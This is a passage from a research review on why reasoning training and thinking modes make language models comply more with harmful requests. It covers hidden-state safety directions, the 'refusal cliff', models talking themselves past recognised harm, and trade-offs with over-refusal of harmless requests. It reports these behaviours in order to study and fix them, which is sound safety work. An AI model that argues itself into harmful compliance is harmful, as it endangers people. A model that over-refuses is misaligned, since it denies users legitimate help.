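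Zhu's explanation relies on two directions in the model's hidden states, one for safety and one for reasoning. The safety direction is the average difference between the hidden states for a stock refusal and for a compliant reply, taken over 520 harmful requests. The reasoning direction is the average difference between those for correct solutions to maths and science problems and for the model's own wrong ones. In the layers Zhu focused on, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about −0.13, after a correction for the uneven spread of hidden states. A step of one unit towards better reasoning would therefore move the model about 0.13 units away from refusal.

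The link is weak, and the reasoning direction may not isolate reasoning. Zhu describes the correct solutions as reference texts, such as official competition solutions, and the incorrect ones as written by the model, so the direction may partly distinguish human writing from the model's.

They then measured displacement, which is how far training moved a hidden state along the safety direction:

displacement = (state after training − state before training) · safety direction

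A negative value means movement away from refusal. In the 7B model, the average over layers 15 to 19 was −7.08, as the account predicts. In the 3B model, some layers moved toward refusal and others away from it, and the average over layers 20 to 26 was almost exactly zero.

Zhu and colleagues also report that requests with larger shifts away from refusal showed larger increases in harm, with correlations of 0.48 for the 3B model and 0.28 for the 7B model. But if a negative shift means less refusal, its correlation with rising harm should be negative. The positive correlations support their conclusion only if they calculated the change in harm as the earlier score minus the later one, which their description leaves unclear.

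Their remedy, the Safety-Direction Penalty, discourages this movement during training. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, and they add a term to it:

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.5 × (average squared displacement over the chosen layers)

If the displacements in two layers were 2 and −4, the extra term would be 0.5 × (4 + 16) / 2 = 5. Because the displacements are squared, movement in either direction increases the term. The method needs no safety examples during training, because it computes displacement on the reasoning problems.

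With the penalty, harmful answers from the 7B model fell from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below the 13.3% it started with. For the 3B model, Zhu and colleagues first applied the penalty to seven layers, which only reduced harmful answers to 18.7%, and hidden states in later layers still moved. Extending the penalty to 14 layers reduced the rate to 10.0%, the same as before training. Because they used results on the harmful requests to decide whether to add layers, the 3B model's final score does not come from an independent test.

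GPQA accuracy was 31.3% for the 7B model and 25.9% for the 3B model, lower than before any reasoning training. Each figure comes from one run with a standard error of about two points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the 7B model's small gain from reasoning training, from 33.3% to 35.7%, disappeared. AIME scores did not clearly fall.

A bigger problem is that the penalty reduced harm largely by suppressing the long thinking that the training data had taught the model to do. In the 7B model, the share of responses with a thinking section fell from 60% to 18%, and 42% of the responses that still had one were harmful, about the same share as before.

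The 3B model, by contrast, now wrote a thinking section every time. The judge counted 270 of its 300 responses as safe, but 181 of these were repetitive loops, and 56 of the loops contained some harmful material. Only 89 of the 300 were clear refusals. The share of harmful answers did not rise or fall steadily with the penalty's weight. It was 7.7% at a weight of 0.01, 18.0% at 0.1 and 10.0% at 0.5. If refusal had returned because the hidden states were held in place, the weakest penalty should not have produced the fewest harmful answers.

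### The refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues call the late drop in refusal scores in poorly aligned reasoning models the "refusal cliff". They take it to mean that these models detect the harm and intend to refuse, but lose that intention at the fixed tokens that close the thinking section. Before the drop, the scores were about as high as those of well-aligned models. When Yin's group cut the thinking short and forced an answer, the drop shrank and refusals increased.

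The probe's scores at the end of thinking are more trustworthy than its earlier ones. Yin and colleagues trained the probe only on hidden states from the final token, after thinking had ended, and applied it to every earlier position. It was over 95% accurate at the final position, but no comparable evidence shows that a high score halfway through means the model is about to refuse. The claim that the intention to refuse lasts until the end depends on those earlier scores.

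Their test of attention heads is better evidence that the last step matters, since removing a few heads that pushed against refusal there made harmful answers much rarer. They warn that removing heads could harm other abilities, and prefer a remedy that uses training. They chose the 700 of 40,000 safety examples with the largest gap between the earlier score and the final one, and used them to fine-tune two models that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's reasoning. On JailbreakBench, harmful answers fell from 31.2% to 3.0% in the 7B model and from 32.0% to 5.0% in the 8B model. Training on all 40,000 examples reduced harmful answers slightly more, to 1.0% and 2.5%, but lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by about two points, compared with one point or less for the 700.

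Yin's group attribute their improvement to how they chose their 700 examples, but their main results compare that set with much larger ones, so a random 700 might have done as well. Yong and Bach drew their 50 examples at random from a larger collection and got a comparable improvement, though on a different model and test.

Other work focuses on how the model's reasoning begins. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that in models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence can fully determine whether the model refuses. *First Token Matters* (2026) attributes the failure to the first word, because in the last layers words such as "Okay" become the model's top predictions and override the safety signal. This happened whether or not the response turned out harmful, so the first word alone cannot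 explain which requests a model refuses.

If the opening often settles the outcome, the cliff may be where the probe detects a decision the model has already made. But Yin's results from removing attention heads suggest that a late change can still reverse that decision.

### Failed recognition or failed refusal?

In all three accounts, the models still recognize harm but fail to act on it. Yan and colleagues, however, report that after they trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8k, its hidden states separated harmful from harmless requests less well, at least with thinking off.

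The strongest evidence that models still recognize harmful requests after reasoning training comes from Zhu and colleagues. They trained a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it was about 98% accurate before and after reasoning training in both models. The task may have been easy, since the two kinds of request came from different datasets and probably differ in style as well as in harm.

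Refusal fell less than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction states that the refusal rate drops from over 90% to chance, but the trained models still refused about 75% to 80% of the harmful requests. The drop to chance was in the accuracy of a second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse. That accuracy could not fall far, because the untrained 3B model refused so often that always guessing "refuse" was right 91.7% of the time. The probe first beat this at layer 18, with 92.3%.

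The disagreement with Yan's group may be mostly about measurement. The figure they give for the probe score at the blank line is for refusal, and they base their claim about recognition on comparing plots. Their score is a dot product, which shrinks when two groups of hidden states move closer together, even if the groups remain distinct. Zhu's group trained a new probe after fine-tuning, which can detect whatever difference is left. Training could therefore have weakened the signal of harm without removing it.

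Yong and Bach's measurements of perceived harm depended heavily on which tokens they used to build their perceived-harm direction. StrongReject requests registered as safe when they built it from response tokens, but as clearly harmful when they built it from request tokens.

The drift and self-jailbreaking explanations agree well. Both groups studied versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on long reasoning and found that the hidden states had moved towards compliance. Both also saw models raise concerns and then find reasons to dismiss them. Yan's explanation is compatible with both, because damage to shared neurons could be one cause of the drift.

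If excuses cause most of the harm, having a model answer without thinking first should remove most of it, but if training has damaged refusal itself, the harm should remain. The low rates of harm in Zhu's responses without thinking suggest that excuses are the main cause. Yan's results for Phi3.5-Mini, which has no thinking mode, instead suggest that training damaged refusal, since the model's misalignment rate rose after training on GSM8k but not after training on the copy-and-paste data. Both processes may occur, with excuses mattering more in models that have learned to think at length.

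The self-jailbreaking and refusal-cliff explanations also differ on timing. Yong and Bach found that perceived harm fell at particular sentences during the thinking, whereas Yin and colleagues found a refusal score that stayed high until the end. But the two groups measured different things, and the scores swing back and forth in the one response that Yong and Bach plot sentence by sentence. Averaging many such responses could produce the steady score that Yin and colleagues found.

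The success of the remedies gives little reason to prefer one explanation over another, because safety examples should help whether training has erased refusal, suppressed it or taught the model to argue its way around it. Yin's result counts against complete erasure, since 700 examples repaired models that had already finished their reasoning training. Yong and Bach's result isn't evidence either way, because they mixed in the safety examples from the start and so may have prevented the loss instead of reversing it. None of the tests of these remedies measured how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement may come from models becoming more reluctant to answer in general.

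## When does stronger reasoning raise harmful compliance, and when does it not?

Letting a model think before it answers raises harmful compliance in most comparisons, though the size of the increase varies greatly depending on which judge scores the responses. The effect of training is less predictable because it depends on both the training method and the starting model.

### Thinking on against thinking off

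Yan and colleagues found a rise in all four Qwen3 models they tested. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison on four sizes of Qwen3, using 1,636 harmful requests from two public collections, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench. Their main judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each final answer safe or unsafe. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Qwen3 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and judged the answers with Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting unsafe text.

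The table shows the percentage of harmful answers with thinking off and then on.

| Qwen3 size | Latif, Haiku 4.5 | Latif, SORRY-Bench's own judge | Latif, Llama Guard 2 | Mao, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 → 52.8 | 68.8 → 82.8 | 20.1 → 33.3 | – |
| 1.7B | 31.7 → 40.8 | 50.6 → 72.8 | 9.3 → 21.8 | – |
| 4B | 16.4 → 18.9 | 31.3 → 53.2 | 4.3 → 10.1 | – |
| 8B | 18.3 → 20.0 | 37.1 → 58.6 | 3.6 → 9.1 | 35.4 → 41.4 |
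| 14B | – | – | – | 32.3 → 35.6 |
| 32B | – | – | – | 30.9 → 41.5 |

Compliance rises in every pair, but the 8B model's increase is 1.7 points under Haiku and 21.5 under SORRY-Bench's own judge. The smaller increase just misses statistical significance (p = 0.0535). The two figures cover different sets of requests, because SORRY-Bench's judge scored only the SORRY-Bench ones. That judge is also much more lenient. On those requests, it counted 17.0% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as compliance, while Haiku counted 3.4%. Thinking may mostly add answers that SORRY-Bench's judge counts as compliance and Haiku does not, such as partial help.

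Latif and colleagues also had Haiku label the thinking text, and counted a response as unsafe if either the thinking or the answer was unsafe. This raised the gap to 5.2 points for the 8B model and 13.4 for the 1.7B. Including the thinking text can raise the unsafe rate only for thinking mode, because there is no such text to judge when the mode is off. The measure still matters for open models, whose users can read the thinking.

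Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *SafeRBench*, where they gave Qwen3 models 1,128 harmful requests, split evenly between low, medium and high risk. Thinking made answers riskier in the smallest model (0.6B) and the largest (235B), but in mid-sized models it made answers less risky and refusals more common.

Gao's scoring is a more likely explanation than disguised requests for why Mao's group found a rise where Gao's found a fall, because Latif's and Yan's requests were mostly plain and they found rises too. In Gao's study, a language model scored the risk of each answer from 0 to 3, and the average score can fall while seriously harmful answers become more common. If ten answers all score 1, the average is 1. If seven score 0 and three score 3, the average drops to 0.9, but three answers now have the highest risk score. Gao and colleagues also detected refusals by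 searching for stock phrases, so a model that declined in other words would count as not refusing.

These differences don't show that Gao's result is wrong. But three other groups, using different requests and judges, found that thinking raised compliance in mid-sized Qwen3 models, so it probably makes this family somewhat more compliant.

### Why over-refusal matters

A model that refuses every request has a harmful compliance rate of zero, so a low rate is only good if the model still answers harmless requests. Ri and colleagues measured both harmful compliance and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They used 2,500 harmful requests, mostly from WildJailbreak, and 2,885 harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each request, they sampled 32 answers with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether the majority refused.

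Between 70% and 97% of requests kept the same label, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Among the rest, thinking moved Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning towards compliance, so they answered more harmful requests but also refused fewer harmless ones. It moved OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards refusal, and none of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

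Latif's and Mao's comparisons in the table above used only harmful requests, so they cannot show whether Qwen3 became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just readier to answer everything. For Qwen3-8B, Ri's results suggest that it became readier to answer everything. Either way, harmful compliance rises and the case counts as RIM, but the remedy would differ. A developer could correct a general readiness to answer by making the model more cautious, though the model would lose some of the helpfulness it had gained. If the model has lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, more caution would only make it wrongly refuse more requests.

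### Do models talk themselves into complying?

Ri's group used a probe to predict the final decision from a model's activations at the first thinking token. The signal it detects rises sharply at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In most of the models, the text of the first thinking word predicts almost nothing about the decision.

These results don't rule out self-jailbreaking, the idea that models argue themselves into helping. The probe predicts the decision the model reaches after thinking, so if a model reliably invented excuses for a certain kind of request, its compliance would be just as predictable from the start.

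A second experiment tests more directly the role of thinking. Ri and colleagues generated eight chains of thought per request, cut each one short at several points, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of those answers that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After only the first fifth of the chain, average disagreement was already below 0.2, roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split. So if excuses affect the decision to comply, most of them must do so early in the chain.

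The reasoning text sometimes switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. In 71% to 92% of these switches, depending on the model, the likely answer did not change significantly. When it did change, it nearly always moved the same way as the text. So reasoning sometimes changes the answer, but much of what reads like deliberation has no measurable effect on it.

Mao and colleagues put more emphasis on the excuses models make for complying. In nearly 80% of the unsafe responses they analysed, the model recognized the risk but answered anyway. In more than half of these cases it assumed a warning would be enough, and in most of the others it reinterpreted the request as innocent.

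Those percentages describe what the model wrote, which may not have caused its answers. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 30.9% of Mao's requests with thinking off and 41.5% with it on. Unless thinking also turned many harmful answers into refusals, it can account for only about a quarter of the harmful answers in thinking mode, and under a tenth for the 14B model. The excuses may well explain the harmful answers that thinking adds, but the models would probably have given most of their harmful answers without them.

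### Training by imitation and training by reward

Most of the training experiments described so far used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model instead writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those that reach the correct answer. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that RLVR preserves safety while SFT damages it. They tested six RLVR models and two SFT models, along with the models these were trained from, on 1,418 harmful requests from five collections. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 after SFT.

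The fall with RLVR comes entirely from two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This is a base model, meaning it has not had the later training that produces an assistant. It already gave harmful answers to about 63% of the requests in the largest collection, so it had little safety to lose. The next table covers only the models that started from finished assistants, with rates calculated from Cho's results for each collection.

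| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1-32B) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

RLVR increased harmful answers far less than SFT did, but they still rose in all three cases. The 32B model's increase came almost entirely from the largest collection, I-BeaverTails, where its rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on 1,000 requests, which is too large a change to be sampling noise.

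The comparison also doesn't control for how much each method improved reasoning. Cho and colleagues say their RLVR training maintained or modestly improved it. If harm grows with reasoning strength, a method that improves reasoning only slightly should do little harm, regardless of how else it differs from SFT. A fairer test would compare RLVR and SFT models whose reasoning had improved by the same amount.

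### The theory behind the RLVR result

Cho's group also offer a mathematical argument. They picture the model as first choosing a path, meaning a general way of responding, and then writing the text. For a given prompt, path r has a probability g(r) of earning the reward and a probability s(r) of being safe. RLVR maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the number β sets the strength of that penalty. The best solution multiplies each path's original probability by a weight, w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), and rescales the results to add up to one. The change in safety then obeys this bound:

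|change in average safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

E[w] is the average weight under the starting model. The covariance Cov(s, w) is negative if the paths that earn rewards tend to be less safe, positive if they tend to be safer, and zero if there is no linear relation.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely paths. Path A always earns the reward and is safe 60% of the time, while path B never earns it and is always safe. Average safety starts at 80%. If β gives A a weight of 3 and B a weight of 1, training raises A's probability from 50% to 75%, and average safety falls to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 100% = 70%. The covariance between weight and safety is −0.2 and the average weight is 2, so the bound is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, which equals the 10-point fall. If both paths were safe 80% of the time, the covariance would be zero and safety would not change.

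The bound offers little protection at the settings Cho's group used. With β at 0.001 or below, A's weight would be at least e^1000 times B's, so the best solution would drop B and safety would fall to 60%.

A more serious problem is that the argument treats each prompt separately, although a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts. In the argument, a harmful request gets no maths reward on any path, so every path keeps its original probability and safety on that request cannot change. This would be true of a table with a separate entry for every prompt, but in a neural network an update that improves maths can also change how the model answers a request for malware. Yan's explanation, in which maths and refusal compete for neurons, depends on these shared weights. The theory therefore assumes that the disputed process does not occur, and the case for RLVR has to rest on the measurements.

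### Mixed results from other models

Other measurements are less favourable to RLVR. Some of the unsafe models in Yong and Bach's study were trained only by reinforcement learning. SFT doesn't always make models less safe. A 14B model that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned became better at science questions and slightly safer.

The Allen Institute for AI released its open OLMo 3 models at each stage of training. The Instruct branch answers directly, while the Think branch reasons first. Latif and colleagues could therefore measure the percentage of unsafe answers from the 7B versions of both after each stage. The middle stage, preference training, uses pairs of better and worse answers.

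| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Preference training | 5.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The Think branch is less safe at every stage, but the two branches were trained on different data, so reasoning may not be the cause. Within each branch, preference training raised the harmful compliance rate on both tests. Reinforcement learning then lowered it in three of four cases and raised it by only 0.9 points in the fourth. A difference that small means little, since the same Instruct model scored 3.0% in one SORRY-Bench run and 3.9% in another.

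The OLMo developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Before this training, the model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests. Training on maths lowered that rate to 35.1% but raised the rate on AILuminate from 35.4% to 39.2%. Training on instruction-following lowered the SORRY-Bench rate to 10.3%, while training on general tasks raised it to 55.7%. These results vary so widely that the use of reinforcement learning alone predicts little about safety, and what the training rewards probably matters more.

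### Commercial models and reasoning about safety rules

A model can reason well and still rarely comply with harmful requests. Latif's group found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave unsafe answers to only 2.5% to 4.3% of AILuminate requests and 3.4% to 5.5% of SORRY-Bench requests. VibeThinker-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests in each benchmark.

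The commercial figures are slightly too low. About a fifth of GPT-5.5's responses were empty or blocked by OpenAI's filters, and Latif and colleagues counted these as safe. Without those responses, GPT-5.5's rates are 3.0% and 4.3%. The judge, Haiku, also comes from the same company as the two Claude models. The researchers did not run these models with thinking off, so we cannot tell from the results whether thinking makes them safer or less safe.

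One possible reason for low rates is training that teaches a model to reason about safety itself. In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced an influential version called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. This kind of training might explain why thinking made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse, while it made the other three models more likely to comply.

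Later methods have applied the idea to small open models, but they can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, which tests of harmful requests alone would miss. One of them, STAR-1, fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples of reasoning from safety policies. When Ri and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. The same examples had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, where over-refusal fell from 44.9% to 14.8% and harmful compliance rose from 26.5% to 71.7%. These test sets are deliberately difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but they do show how readily reducing one problem can worsen the other.

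Mao's group had each model rewrite only the reasoning steps in which it had overridden its own recognition of harm, then fine-tuned it on the corrected reasoning. Across five safety tests, Qwen3-32B's average rate of harmful answers fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, while its average score on maths, science and coding tests fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%. The safety tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it is unknown whether the model also became more likely to refuse those.

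Latif and colleagues tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer with an evolution strategy, which makes randomly altered copies of a model, scores their answers and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. At each step, they also pulled the weights back towards their starting values. With only 30 training requests, half of them harmless, unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and accuracy on 200 maths problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. The result comes from one training run, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers in both training and the final test. The researchers had also checked earlier versions on the same test requests. Their training rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests, but they did not measure whether the model wrongly refused such requests afterwards.
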